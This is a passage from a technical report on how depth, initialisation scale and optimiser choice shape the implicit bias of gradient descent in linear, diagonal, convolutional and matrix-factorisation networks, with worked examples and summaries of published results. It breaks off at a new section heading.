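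A convolutional network has the same kind of penalty, but on frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a vector as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It turns circular convolution into entry-by-entry multiplication and leaves the sum of squares unchanged. A convolutional network whose filters are as long as the input is therefore a diagonal network applied to the Fourier coefficients β̂ₖ. Its penalty is NΣ|β̂ₖ|^(2/N), so gradient descent tends towards classifiers made of few frequencies.

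### One training point, three classifiers

A single training point, x = (1, 2) with label +1, is enough to distinguish the three architectures. It gives the constraint β₁ + 2β₂ ≥ 1.

The shortest vector that satisfies the constraint is (0.2, 0.4), which points along (1, 2). A two-layer diagonal network minimises |β₁| + |β₂| instead. A unit of β₂ contributes twice as much to the constraint as a unit of β₁, so the minimum is at (0, 0.5), where β₁ is zero.

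For the convolutional network, the two frequencies are the sum and the difference of the entries, each divided by √2, so the input's Fourier coefficients are 3/√2 and −1/√2. Weight on the sum changes the output three times as much as the same weight on the difference, so a two-layer network puts all its weight on the sum. This makes β₁ − β₂ zero, which gives β = (1/3, 1/3).

| Network | Final direction | Score and label for (1, −0.7) | Score and label for (1, −0.3) |
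|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, or fully connected at any depth | (1, 2) | −0.4, negative | 0.4, positive |
| Two-layer convolutional | (1, 1) | 0.3, positive | 0.7, positive |
| Two-layer diagonal | (0, 1) | −0.7, negative | −0.3, negative |

All three classifiers label the training point correctly, but which one predicts best depends on the task. The diagonal network's bias helps if the true rule uses a single coordinate, and the convolutional network's bias helps if the true rule weights the coordinates equally.

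Gunasekar and colleagues prove the theorem assuming that the loss tends to zero, that the weights converge in direction to a classifier with a positive margin, and that the gradients with respect to β converge in direction. For convolutional networks, they also assume that the phases of the Fourier coefficients converge. Their results hold for almost all separable datasets and almost all starting weights. They do not determine the penalty on β for filters much shorter than the input, which practical convolutional networks use.

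With more than two layers, the exponent 2/N is below one, so the diagonal and convolutional penalties are no longer convex. The theorem then guarantees only a stationary point, which can be a poor solution. In a three-layer diagonal network on the same training point, the penalty Σ|βᵢ|^(2/3) is 0.63 at (0, 0.5) and 1 at (1, 0). But (1, 0) is still a local minimum, because the penalty rises so steeply near zero that making β₂ slightly positive adds more to it than the accompanying decrease in β₁ removes.

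Gradient flow does end there from some starting points. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) analyses diagonal networks on this training point, mainly to study another optimiser. Suppose the three factors of coefficient j start at the same positive value wⱼ(0). If we rescale time, which doesn't change the path, their shared value wⱼ grows at rate xⱼwⱼ², so it reaches infinity at time 1/(xⱼwⱼ(0)). The coefficient whose factors reach infinity first determines the classifier's direction. If the factors start at 3 for the first coefficient and 1 for the second, the times are 1/3 and 1/2, and the classifier tends to the direction (1, 0). It then labels (1, −0.7) positive, unlike the two-layer diagonal network.

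Even where the limit is unique, training may take very long to approach it. In the two-layer diagonal network with equal factors, β₂/β₂(0) is always the square of β₁/β₁(0), as in the regression example with the same input. Starting from (1, 1), the network passes through (10, 100), where the first coefficient is still a tenth of the second. The loss at that point is exp(−210), which is below 10⁻⁹¹ and lower than any practical training run reaches. Starting from (0.0001, 0.0001), the network passes through (0.01, 1), where the first coefficient is already a hundredth of the second and the loss is still 0.13. The size of the starting coefficients can therefore matter a great deal in practice, even though it does not affect the limit.

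### Diagonal networks in regression

In regression, the weights converge to a finite point that depends on their initial values. For a two-layer diagonal network, we can calculate this dependence exactly.

Write each coefficient as βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and start both uᵢ and vᵢ at √α. The subtraction allows negative coefficients and makes the starting function exactly zero. (A product of two factors, one of which starts at zero, follows the same path at a different speed.) Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Leaving out the index, the two parameters follow

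du/dt = −2ug and dv/dt = 2vg

Let m be the integral of −4g over time so far. Then u² = αe^m and v² = αe^(−m), so

β = α(e^m − e^(−m)) = 2α sinh(m)

and therefore m = arsinh(β/2α), where arsinh is the inverse of sinh. Since m is a running total of gradients, this is a mirror flow, and its potential has gradient arsinh(βᵢ/2α) in each entry. Integrating gives

H(β) = Σᵢ [βᵢ arsinh(βᵢ/2α) − √(βᵢ² + 4α²)]

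Woodworth and colleagues published this potential in 2020. Training from zero ends at the coefficient vector with the smallest H among all those that fit the data.

For the same network, depth and data, changing the scale α can give training an ℓ₂ bias, an ℓ₁ bias or anything in between. When α is much larger than the coefficients, arsinh(βᵢ/2α) is close to βᵢ/2α. The gradient of H is then nearly proportional to β, as it is for the sum of squares, so training ends near the solution with the smallest ℓ₂ norm. When α is very small, arsinh(βᵢ/2α) is close to log(|βᵢ|/α) with the sign of βᵢ. As α shrinks, the term log(1/α), which is the same for every non-zero coefficient, dominates. H then behaves like log(1/α) times the ℓ₁ norm, so training ends near the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is often sparse.

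Changing the depth alters how quickly the bias moves to ℓ₁. With three layers, βᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, and we start both parameters at the cube root of α. The same calculation gives

β = α[(1 − m)⁻³ − (1 + m)⁻³]

where m is again proportional to the integral of −g. It can approach 1 but never reach it, since β would then be infinite.

In the earlier example with input (1, 2) and output 5, the minimum-norm solution is (1, 2) and the minimum-ℓ₁ solution is (0, 2.5). The final value of β₁ therefore measures how far the bias has moved from minimum norm towards minimum ℓ₁. The running total for β₂ is always twice the one for β₁ because the second entry of the input is twice the first.

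| Starting scale α | Final β₁, two layers | Final β₁, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.858 |
| 0.1 | 0.456 | 0.284 |
| 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.006 |

With two layers, β₂ has to grow by a factor of about 2.5/α to fit the example. In that time β₁ grows by roughly the square root of this factor, so it ends near √(2.5α). With three layers, β₂ reaches 2.5 when its running total is just below 1. The total for β₁ is then just below ½, so β₁ is at most about 7.7α. The unneeded coefficient keeps growing exponentially in the shallower network, but in the deeper one it stays within a fixed multiple of its starting scale.

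### How close to the ℓ₁ solution

In *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, Matt and Stöger (2025) proved that this difference between two layers and three or more holds in general. They measured the distance between the endpoint of gradient flow and the ℓ₁ solution, which they assume is unique in their main results.

Their two-layer rate depends on a constant ϱ, which is defined by the changes to the ℓ₁ solution that leave the training predictions the same. Such a change may reduce the absolute values of the coefficients that the solution uses, but it must also make some unused coefficients non-zero. The constant ϱ is the largest possible ratio of that reduction to the total absolute value added on the unused coefficients. It is always below 1, because otherwise some change would give another fit with an ℓ₁ norm no larger than the solution's. In the example, the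 change (2, −1) reduces |β₂| by 1 and increases |β₁| by 2, so ϱ = ½.

With two layers, the error shrinks in proportion to α^(1−ϱ), which is √α in the example. With three or more layers, it shrinks in proportion to α, whatever ϱ is. Matt and Stöger also proved matching lower bounds, the first for this problem, so a better proof could not improve the slower two-layer rate. The constants in front of these rates depend on ϱ and the depth.

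The gap matters most when ϱ is close to 1, which can happen when the measurements are noisy. Matt and Stöger tested this on problems with 300 unknown coefficients, five of them non-zero, and 60 random measurements. Without noise, the ℓ₁ solution recovered the five true coefficients and both rates appeared as predicted. With noise, an exact fit has to reproduce the noise too, so the ℓ₁ solution used many more coefficients and ϱ rose close to 1. Two-layer networks then approached the ℓ₁ solution very slowly as α fell, while networks with three, six and nine layers did much better.

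Matt and Stöger also measured the error in recovering the true coefficients, which is what matters for prediction. With 3 per cent noise, networks of three or more layers matched the ℓ₁ solution from moderately small initialisations, but the two-layer network did not match it even at α = 10⁻⁷. This is one of the clearer cases in which extra depth improves the result without changing the function class, though the problem has a sparse answer. They computed the endpoints by mirror descent on the potentials instead of training the networks' weights, so the experiment does not test the effect of finite steps on the weights.

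Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, ran gradient descent on the models themselves and found a similar division. A one-layer model recovered a sparse vector only when they added an ℓ₁ penalty to the loss; changing the starting scale or adding an ℓ₂ penalty instead did not work. Deeper linear models recovered it without any penalty.

Fully connected and diagonal networks thus respond to depth in opposite ways. Adding layers to a fully connected network leaves the endpoint farther from the minimum-norm solution when training starts from the same small function. In a two-layer diagonal network, adding a third layer brings the endpoint closer to the ℓ₁ solution at the same α. The three-layer network does this with larger starting weights. At α = 10⁻⁶, each weight starts at 0.01 with three layers and at 0.001 with two.

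### When the starting weights are unequal

All of these diagonal networks started with the same weights for every coefficient. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*. They fix a pattern of starting weights, multiply the whole pattern by s, and let s go to zero. In ordinary two-layer diagonal networks, the pattern stops mattering in this limit, and the endpoint is an ℓ₁ solution. With three or more layers, the endpoint minimises a weighted ℓ₁ norm whose weights depend on the pattern.

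The explanation is that the coefficients become noticeable one at a time. While they are all tiny, the prediction errors hardly change, so the pull on each coefficient is nearly constant. The time a coefficient takes to become noticeable is a distance, fixed by the starting pattern, divided by a speed, fixed by how strongly its feature correlates with the outputs. The first coefficient to emerge quickly settles at its best value. This changes the errors, and the other coefficients continue from the positions they had reached, at new speeds. In the limit, training consists of long plateaus with short bursts of learning between them, and the distances become the weights in the final norm.

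With three layers and factors that all start close to a positive value a, the distance for positive growth is about 1/a per unit. In the example with β₁ + 2β₂ = 5, the solution (5, 0) is therefore at a distance of about 5/a₁, and the solution (0, 2.5) is at about 2.5/a₂. If the first coefficient's factors start more than twice as large as the second's, the network ends near (5, 0), however small they all are. The first coefficient dominates under the same condition in the three-layer classification example.

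Zhao and colleagues give an example with four features and two training examples. The ordinary ℓ₁ solution uses features 3 and 4, with coefficients 1.43 and −0.20. Halving the weight on the first coefficient in the ℓ₁ norm changes the solution to features 1 and 4, with coefficients 1.0 and −0.71. Both solutions fit the data perfectly and are equally sparse. So for deep diagonal networks, small initialisation favours sparse solutions, but knowing that the initialisation is small isn't enough to predict which one training will find.

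These results describe a limit that ordinary training does not reach. At ordinary starting scales, the phases overlap. To show the plateaus clearly, Zhao and colleagues initialised a related model at a scale of 10⁻⁶⁰ and needed high-precision arithmetic to train it.

### Another optimiser, another endpoint

The endpoints above depend on gradient descent as well as on the networks. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a variant of gradient descent designed to find solutions around which the loss is flat. At each step it moves the weights a short distance r uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Moon and colleagues proved that, on a one-layer model, SAM reaches the same ℓ₂ maximum-margin classifier as gradient descent. With two diagonal layers, the outcome can change, even when the only training point is (1, 2).

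One version of SAM moves every weight uphill by exactly r. If both factors of coefficient j start at the same positive value wⱼ, and again after a change of clock, each factor follows

dwⱼ/dt = xⱼ(wⱼ − r)

A factor that starts above r grows, and one that starts below r shrinks. With r = 1, starting all the factors at 2 leads to the direction (0, 1). If the first coefficient's factors start at 2 and the second's at 0.5, the second coefficient shrinks to zero and the direction is (1, 0). If all the factors start at 0.5, the whole function shrinks to zero and the network never learns to classify the point. Gradient descent reaches the direction (0, 1) from all three starts.

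The more common version moves the weights a total distance r uphill along the gradient. Moon and colleagues proved that if the loss tends to zero and the direction converges, the limit is the same ℓ₁ maximum-margin direction as for gradient descent, but the path to it can be quite different. Coefficient βⱼ grows at the relative rate 2xⱼ(1 − rxⱼ/n), where n increases with the size of the weights. If all the weights start at 0.8 and r = 1, then n is about 2.53, and the rates are 1.21 for the first coefficient and 0.84 for the second. The weaker feature's coefficient grows faster at first, and the order of the rates reverses once n passes 3.

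In datasets with more features, the largest coefficient can belong to each feature in turn, from weakest to strongest. Moon and colleagues also derived a lower bound on how large a weaker feature's coefficient can become relative to the strongest feature's, and for some inputs the bound on this ratio is above ten. If training stops during this phase, the network's predictions differ from those it would make in the limit. Moon and colleagues found a milder version of the effect in a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, where SAM emphasised faint background pixels more than gradient descent did.

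Sign gradient flow, the stand-in for Adam, also changes where training ends. In the regression example with input (1, 2) and output 5, when every factor of a diagonal network starts at 0.01, all the gradients have the same sign until the model fits. The factors therefore grow at the same speed, and the two coefficients stay equal. Training ends at (5/3, 5/3) with any number of layers, whereas gradient flow on the two-layer network ends near (0.016, 2.49).

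With more examples, the signs can change during training, and depth can then make a difference. Jacobs and colleagues show that for N balanced diagonal layers, sign gradient flow has a potential proportional to Σ|βᵢ|^(1+1/N), apart from a term that depends on the initialisation. The exponent is 1.5 with two layers and 1.33 with three, and it approaches 1, the value that favours sparsity, only as the number of layers goes to infinity. Ordinary gradient flow already has a geometry that favours sparsity with two layers.

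Unlike in ordinary mirror flow, the potential alone does not determine the endpoint here, because the signs of the gradients need not be combinations of the training inputs. In the same work, Jacobs and colleagues trained diagonal networks with Adam on 80 examples whose true classifier was sparse. The deeper network still came closer to recovering that classifier, as the exponents suggest.

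## Why more layers favour low-rank matrices

The end-to-end matrix has only one row when the network has a single output, so it has at most one non-zero singular value, but it can have several when there are more outputs. Training can then enlarge one singular value while the others stay near zero. Adding layers makes the singular values grow more unevenly.

### How singular values grow

Any matrix W is a sum of rank-one pieces σuvᵀ, where σ is a singular value and u and v are vectors of length one. In 2019 Arora and colleagues worked out how fast each σ changes in a balanced linear network. Rotating u or v does not change σ to first order, so dσ/dt = uᵀ(dW/dt)v. The earlier formula for the preconditioner's multipliers, with τ = σ, then gives

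dσ/dt = −N σ^(2−2/N) uᵀGv

The factor uᵀGv is the component of the gradient along this piece of W. With one layer, the power of σ is zero, so a singular value's size doesn't affect how fast it changes. With two layers, its speed is proportional to its size, and with more layers, it depends more strongly on size.

To see how this makes the singular values grow at different times, suppose we observe every entry of a diagonal target matrix with diagonal entries 2 and 1, and start W at 0.001 times the identity. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, each singular value σ of W follows dσ/dt = Nσ^(2−2/N)(s − σ), where s is its target. The last column of the table gives the smaller singular value when the larger one reaches 90 per cent of its target.

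| Layers | Ratio of growth rates for two values in ratio 10 to 1, equal gradient components | Smaller value when the larger reaches 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 31.6 | 0.004 |
| Limit of many layers | 100 | 0.002 |

The one-layer model learns both values together, while the three-layer network almost finishes learning the first before the second becomes visible. In a deep network, the components of a large matrix also appear one after another, from strongest to weakest.

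Since we observe every entry here, all these networks eventually reach the target, and depth affects the result only if training stops early. In *Compressive Sensing*, Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) describe a theorem for symmetric targets in which gradient descent approximates the larger eigenvalues before the smaller ones, with a time gap that widens with depth. Stopping at the right time therefore gives a low-rank approximation of the target.

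If the data don't determine the matrix, the order of learning can also change the endpoint. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement. If the measurement matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, the measured value is 5, and W starts at 0.0001 times the identity, then W stays diagonal and the problem is the earlier regression example in matrix form. The singular values end at about (1, 2) with one layer, (0.016, 2.49) with two and (0.0007, 2.50) with three.

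All three matrices have rank two because no singular value is exactly zero. Researchers therefore often use an effective rank that varies continuously. Cohen and colleagues scale the singular values to add up to one, calculate their entropy and take its exponential. The result is 2 for two equal values and approaches 1 as one becomes much larger than the other. In the example, the effective rank is 1.89 with one layer, 1.04 with two and 1.003 with three.

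In these examples the singular vectors stay fixed. In general they rotate during training, and uᵀGv changes with them. Arora and colleagues proved that the singular vectors of W can stay fixed only when they align with those of the gradient. In their experiments the two sets were roughly aligned for as long as W was changing.

### Experiments with low-rank targets

The main test used the rank-5 and rank-10 completion problems described earlier. Arora and colleagues varied the number of observed entries in steps of 250 and trained factorisations of depth 2, 3 and 4 with no penalty term. They set the step size and the standard deviation of the starting weights to 0.001, and stopped when the training loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or after a million steps. Every depth recovered the matrix well when many entries were observed, but depths 3 and 4 had much lower error on the whole matrix than depth 2 when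 few were. The results varied very little across three random starts.

In experiments on completing a rank-5 matrix from 2,000 entries and fitting 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the deeper factorisation kept small singular values small for longer and then increased them more abruptly, as the equation predicts.

The completion experiment does not isolate the effect of depth on the path, because the networks also start from different functions. With 100 hidden units and initial weights of standard deviation 0.001, the entries of the end-to-end matrix have a typical size of 10⁻⁵ at depth 2, 10⁻⁷ at depth 3 and 10⁻⁹ at depth 4. Smaller initial weights by themselves strengthen the preference for low rank. When Arora and colleagues halved and quartered the standard deviation, the two-layer solutions moved towards lower rank, while the deeper ones did not visibly change. They think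 a two-layer network might eventually match the deeper ones, but only with initial weights far smaller than practitioners normally use.

Chou and colleagues report a similar advantage for depth when each measurement is a random weighted sum of all the matrix's entries. They tried to recover 20 × 20 matrices of rank 2, which have 400 entries but only 76 degrees of freedom. Networks with three and four layers succeeded with close to 76 measurements. Two-layer networks needed noticeably more, though still fewer than 400.

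Notsawo and colleagues found that, for low-rank matrices as for sparse vectors, a shallow model needed an explicit penalty to generalise but deeper linear networks did not.

### The nuclear-norm conjecture

For diagonal networks, gradient descent from small starting weights that are equal across coefficients leads to the solution with the smallest ℓ₁ norm. The corresponding quantity for a matrix is the nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. In 2017 Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on a two-layer factorisation, with small enough steps and small enough starting weights, converges to the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data.

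They proved it for symmetric measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. The theorem assumes that training fits the data and that the endpoint converges as the initialisation shrinks to zero. Commuting symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors. If W starts as a multiple of the identity, it keeps those eigenvectors throughout training, and only its eigenvalues change. The problem then reduces to a diagonal network with non-negative coefficients.

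Arora and colleagues extended the proof to every depth, and three layers are enough to show why it works. Let every eigenvalue start at λ₀, and let mₖ be the running total of the downhill pull on eigenvalue λₖ. The growth equation then gives λₖ^(−1/3) = λ₀^(−1/3) − mₖ, or

mₖ / λ₀^(−1/3) = 1 − (λ₀/λₖ)^(1/3)

As λ₀ goes to zero, the right-hand side tends to 1 for every eigenvalue that ends above zero, and never exceeds 1 for the others. The totals mₖ are also combinations of the measurements. These properties together are the optimality conditions for the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of eigenvalues. For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, that sum is the nuclear norm.

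In the commuting case, the endpoint of gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm at every depth, and a small example shows that it need not minimise anything closer to rank. This counts against the natural guess that depth helps by changing the norm, with deeper networks minimising Σσᵖ for some power p below 1, which is closer to counting the non-zero singular values. Penalties of this form do arise when training includes weight decay.

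Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has both diagonal entries known to be 1 and both off-diagonal entries missing. If gradient descent starts from a small multiple of the identity, the gradient is always diagonal, so W stays diagonal and ends at the identity. The identity has rank two and nuclear norm 2, while the matrix with 1 in every position also fits and has the same nuclear norm but rank one. If both off-diagonal entries are 0.5, the singular values are 1.5 and 0.5, and their square roots sum to 1.93, compared with 2 for the identity. Arora and colleagues used this kind of example to show that, for every p below 1, deep networks do not in general minimise the sum of the singular values raised to the power p.

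The commuting theorem, however, has little bearing on realistic recovery problems. Chou and colleagues point out that a d × d problem can have at most d linearly independent commuting measurements, while determining even a rank-one matrix takes at least 2d − 1. For d = 100, those numbers are 100 and 199. The theorem therefore applies only when there are too few measurements to recover the matrix.

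### Evidence against it

With enough observations, the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm is also the true low-rank matrix, so we cannot tell from an experiment whether training favours low nuclear norm or low rank. Arora and colleagues therefore studied problems with too few observations for nuclear-norm minimisation to recover the true matrix. The trained factorisations had higher nuclear norm, lower effective rank and smaller error than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution. The difference was larger at depth 3 than at depth 2, and depth 4 gave the same results as depth 3.

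Since the conjecture concerns the limit of small starts, a finite experiment could not refute it. In 2020 Razin and Cohen gave an example in which every norm of the matrix grows without bound. It is a 2 × 2 completion problem where both off-diagonal entries are known to be 1, the bottom-right entry is known to be 0, and the top-left entry is missing. Every exact completion has determinant −1. But in a balanced network with at least two layers, a singular value slows to a stop as it approaches zero and never crosses it, so the determinant keeps its starting sign. If training starts from a small multiple of the identity, the determinant is positive, and

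w₁₁w₂₂ > w₁₂w₂₁

always holds. As the network fits the data, the right-hand side approaches 1 and w₂₂ approaches 0, so w₁₁ has to grow without limit. By the time w₂₂ has fallen to 0.01 and the off-diagonal entries are 1, w₁₁ must be above 100. One singular value is then enormous compared with the other, and the effective rank approaches 1.

The completion with the smallest nuclear norm has w₁₁ = 0. Its two singular values are equal, so its effective rank is 2, the highest possible. Training therefore moves away from the solution that the conjecture predicts. The example depends on the sign of the starting determinant, since training can reach a finite solution if that determinant is negative.

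*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* reports that Razin and Cohen instead proposed that training minimises rank, and that there may be no norm or similar quantity that describes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats the nuclear-norm conjecture as false in full generality, but notes that related statements about low-rank recovery hold under suitable assumptions.

The main such assumption is the restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements to roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Chou and colleagues summarise proofs for two layers under this assumption. With high probability, gradient descent from small random weights comes close to the true matrix after a certain number of steps. The proofs require a number of random Gaussian measurements proportional to κ⁶r²d, where r is the rank and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest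 non-zero singular value. That is far more than the matrix's roughly 2rd degrees of freedom, and it is not known whether the dependence on κ or the square of r is necessary. Chou and colleagues list the extension to three or more layers as an open problem, so no general recovery theorem yet covers the experiments that show the clearest benefit of depth.

### A greedy search for low rank

Training does not always minimise rank either, because the network with the two known diagonal entries ended at the identity although a rank-one matrix also fitted. In 2020 Li, Luo and Lyu described the process as a greedy search. While the matrix is near zero, the gradient hardly changes, and the rank-one direction along which the loss falls most steeply outgrows all the others. The network then fits the data as well as it can with a rank-one matrix. If an error remains, the direction along which the loss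 now falls most steeply starts to grow, and training continues with rank two, and so on until the matrix fits the data.

They gave theoretical and experimental evidence that gradient flow from an infinitesimal initialisation follows this procedure, which they called Greedy Low-Rank Learning. It resembles learning in diagonal networks, where coefficients emerge one at a time, with plateaus in between. A greedy search often finds a low-rank matrix, but not necessarily one of the lowest possible rank, because its early choices depend only on the gradient at the time.

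This explanation also assumes that one direction grows faster than the others. If the two observed entries are both on the diagonal and both equal 1, the gradient at zero is equally strong in every direction, so gradient strength alone doesn't put any direction ahead. The result then depends on the starting weights and on whether the layers cause the observed entries to affect one another.

### Observations that do not interact

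In a two-layer factorisation, each entry of W is a row of W₂ times a column of W₁. If only the diagonal entries are known, no two observations share a weight, because the i-th diagonal entry uses only the i-th row of W₂ and the i-th column of W₁. Gradient descent therefore fits each entry separately.

From a small random start, the first row and the first column grow towards the same random direction, and the second row and column grow towards another. When both diagonal entries are 1, each off-diagonal entry ends near the cosine of the angle between those directions. The matrix has rank one only if the directions happen to coincide or be opposite, so even an arbitrarily small start doesn't give low rank here.

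With a third layer, each diagonal entry is instead a row of W₃ times the whole of W₂ times a column of W₁, so every observation contributes to the gradient of W₂. In *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, Shin and Yun (2026) identify this coupling as a main source of the low-rank bias and argue that it strengthens with depth. They prove results for observations that form separate blocks along the diagonal. In an earlier version of the paper, they considered the case where only the diagonal is known. They showed that networks with three or more layers are coupled unless they start as diagonal matrices, and linked convergence to rank one to that coupling. The example discussed earlier in this report started from the identity, which is diagonal, so depth made no difference.

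Cohen and colleagues ran simulations that fit this result. They completed 20 × 20 matrices from their diagonals alone, starting from small random end-to-end matrices, with about 300 runs for each depth. A completion could have any rank from 1 to 20. With three layers, the completions already tended strongly towards low effective rank, and with ten they clustered at rank one and looked almost the same as in the infinite-depth limit.

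Two-layer networks can also find low-rank matrices when the observations overlap enough. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) links observed entries that share a row or a column, and defines a pattern of observations as connected if chains of these links join all the entries. In experiments on every pattern in a 3 × 3 matrix, training favoured the lowest rank when the pattern was connected. When the pattern split into groups that each filled a complete block, training reached the lowest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. When it split into incomplete groups, training reached neither. In a talk on the same work, *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models*, Bai (2024) gave one example where training reached the lowest nuclear norm although the measurements did not commute, and another where it reached the lowest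 rank without the restricted isometry property. These two older conditions, commuting measurements and restricted isometry, are sufficient in their own settings but not necessary. The pattern of observations explains more of the two-layer results, though the evidence comes mostly from small matrices.

Coupling also matters if more data arrive later. A network loses plasticity when early training on limited data leaves it less able to learn from new data. Suppose a two-layer network has learned the identity matrix from its two diagonal entries, and we then add a top-right entry of 1 to the training data. The only rank-one matrix that fits all three entries has 1 at the bottom left. Training on all three entries from a small enough multiple of the identity brings the missing entry close to 1. If training instead resumes from the identity matrix, the missing entry ends slightly below 0. The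 new entry connects the observations, but the network's matrix already has two large singular values, and the loss doesn't penalise keeping both.

Shin and Yun found that this difference between depths holds more generally. Two-layer networks first trained on unconnected observations failed to reach low rank when training continued with further observations that connected the original ones. Deeper networks avoided this problem because the first round of training had already led them towards low rank.

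### Volume instead of rank

Many matrices can share the lowest possible rank, so a preference for low rank does not determine which of them training will reach. Cohen and colleagues propose that training from a small initialisation favours regions with a large volume, as measured in the curved geometry of the end-to-end equation.

In this geometry, a small change to a small singular value counts as a long distance. A region close to a low-rank matrix therefore has more volume than its size in ordinary space suggests. For a 2 × 2 matrix in the limit of infinite depth, the volume per unit of ordinary volume is

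(log σ₁² − log σ₂²) / (σ₁σ₂(σ₁² − σ₂²))

If both off-diagonal entries equal c in the example where both diagonal entries are 1, the singular values are 1 + c and 1 − c. The density is 1 at c = 0, where W is the identity. It rises to 8.6 at c = 0.9 and 134 at c = 0.99, and becomes infinite at c = 1, where W has rank one. On this view, low rank results from large volume, much as a gas fills a container because most arrangements of its molecules are spread out.

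The proposal is most useful for distinguishing between matrices of equal rank. Cohen and colleagues completed a 3 × 3 matrix with three missing entries, which has no rank-one completion but has a two-parameter family of rank-two completions. Most of 500 runs ended near one member of this family. The researchers then estimated the volume around that matrix and around 24 other rank-two completions chosen at random. The volume was largest around the matrix where the runs had clustered, by several orders of magnitude in some comparisons. However, they had picked that matrix by hand from the middle of the cluster and could not rule out others with more volume around them.

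In another test they started with rank-one matrices. Balanced training preserves rank, so every outcome had rank one and rank could not distinguish between them. The 1,072 runs clustered near the completions with the smallest singular value, where the volume formula is largest. But these are also the rank-one completions with the smallest nuclear norm, so this test does not favour volume over the older explanation.

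A deeper difficulty is that gradient flow follows a fixed path from each starting point, and a region's size alone does not draw paths into it. The proposal needs a theorem connecting a region's volume to the share of starting points whose paths end there, and none exists. Chou and colleagues also say that the link is not clearly understood. The density is infinite at every matrix of less than full rank, so any comparison between such matrices also depends on how large a neighbourhood around each one the calculation excludes.

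### When low rank makes a worse classifier

A preference for low rank helps in matrix completion because the true matrix has low rank. In classification with K classes, however, long training often leads to neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink to a single point and these points spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. This arrangement has rank K − 1, which is high when there are many classes.

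In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied how depth affects neural collapse. They treated the features as free parameters, which makes the model a deep linear network with orthogonal inputs, and trained it with cross-entropy loss and no penalty. As in the single-output case, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of a problem that minimises their sum of squares while keeping every margin (the correct class's score minus another class's score) at 1 or more. With two matrices, counting the features as one of them, neural collapse is the unique best solution. With three matrices and at least six classes, or four or more matrices and at least four classes, it is a local but not a global optimum.

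When matrices of a fixed size are multiplied, the product shrinks less if their rank is low. Suppose each matrix has rank r and equal singular values whose squares sum to 1, so each singular value is 1/√r. Multiplying N such matrices with matching singular directions gives a product with Frobenius norm r^(−(N−1)/2), which falls faster with depth when r is larger. A network that uses fewer directions can therefore produce larger scores from the same sum of squared weights.

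For ten classes and five matrices, we can compare neural collapse with a rank-two arrangement in which the classes lie at the corners of a regular decagon.

| Arrangement | Rank | Smallest margin when the scores have norm 1 | Norm of the product | Smallest margin the network gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | 9 | 0.333 | 0.012 | 0.0041 |
| Regular decagon | 2 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 0.0068 |

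The decagon separates the classes far less well than neural collapse does. Neighbouring classes are 36 degrees apart instead of 96, and the normalised margin (the margin when the scores have norm 1) is twelve times smaller. But the network's scores are about twenty times larger for the same weight norm, so its actual margins are larger and its training loss can be lower. Garrod and colleagues describe this as trading discrimination between classes for confidence in the predictions.

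They proved that, in the limit of many layers, the regular polygon is the best arrangement among symmetric solutions whose features all have the same length. The polygon is a softmax code, the arrangement with the largest margins that a network can reach when a narrow layer limits its rank. Depth can lead training to a solution that would otherwise require a bottleneck, even though the function class still contains every matrix. In simulations with ten classes, the effective rank of the final scores fell steadily as they added layers.

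The growth of singular values helps to explain how training reaches a low-rank arrangement. For a special initialisation that keeps the singular vectors fixed, Garrod and colleagues found that the growth rate involves the same power, 2 − 2/N, as in matrix completion. While the scores are small, two matrices make unequal singular values more equal, whereas three or more make them less equal. The network can therefore be close to a low-rank arrangement before the scores are large enough for neural collapse to become stable. Wide layers with random weights counteract this by making the singular values grow at nearly equal rates at first, which may be one reason neural collapse is so common in practice.

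Garrod and colleagues also trained a ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, with extra fully connected ReLU layers at the end. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, the effective rank of the average scores fell as they added layers, and it fell more on MNIST. Across 45 models trained on MNIST, lower effective rank generally went with worse accuracy on new images, though some models with high effective rank also generalised poorly. Because the extra layers are nonlinear, adding them also lets the network compute more functions, so the experiment does not show how much of the fall in rank comes from the parametrisation alone.

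## How width and starting scale affect the result

Hidden width does not appear in the equations for balanced linear networks. Wide and narrow networks that start from ordinary random weights can still train quite differently, because those weights are not balanced and the imbalance grows with width.

A two-layer network with first-layer weights W₁ and second-layer weights W₂ is balanced when W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. If the network has d inputs, d outputs and m hidden units, with m much larger than d, and its starting weights are independent with variance ε², then both products have d eigenvalues close to ε²m. These eigenvalues lie in unrelated directions, so the difference between the products, the imbalance, also has size about ε²m. The end-to-end matrix W₂W₁ starts with singular values of only about ε²√(md), so the imbalance is larger by a factor of about √(m/d), which is 10 for d = 100 and m =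 10,000. Shrinking all the starting weights by the same factor doesn't change this ratio. But gradient flow keeps the imbalance constant while the function grows, so the effect of the imbalance later in training depends on how ε²m compares with the size of the function needed to fit the data.

### Lazy and rich training in one exact example

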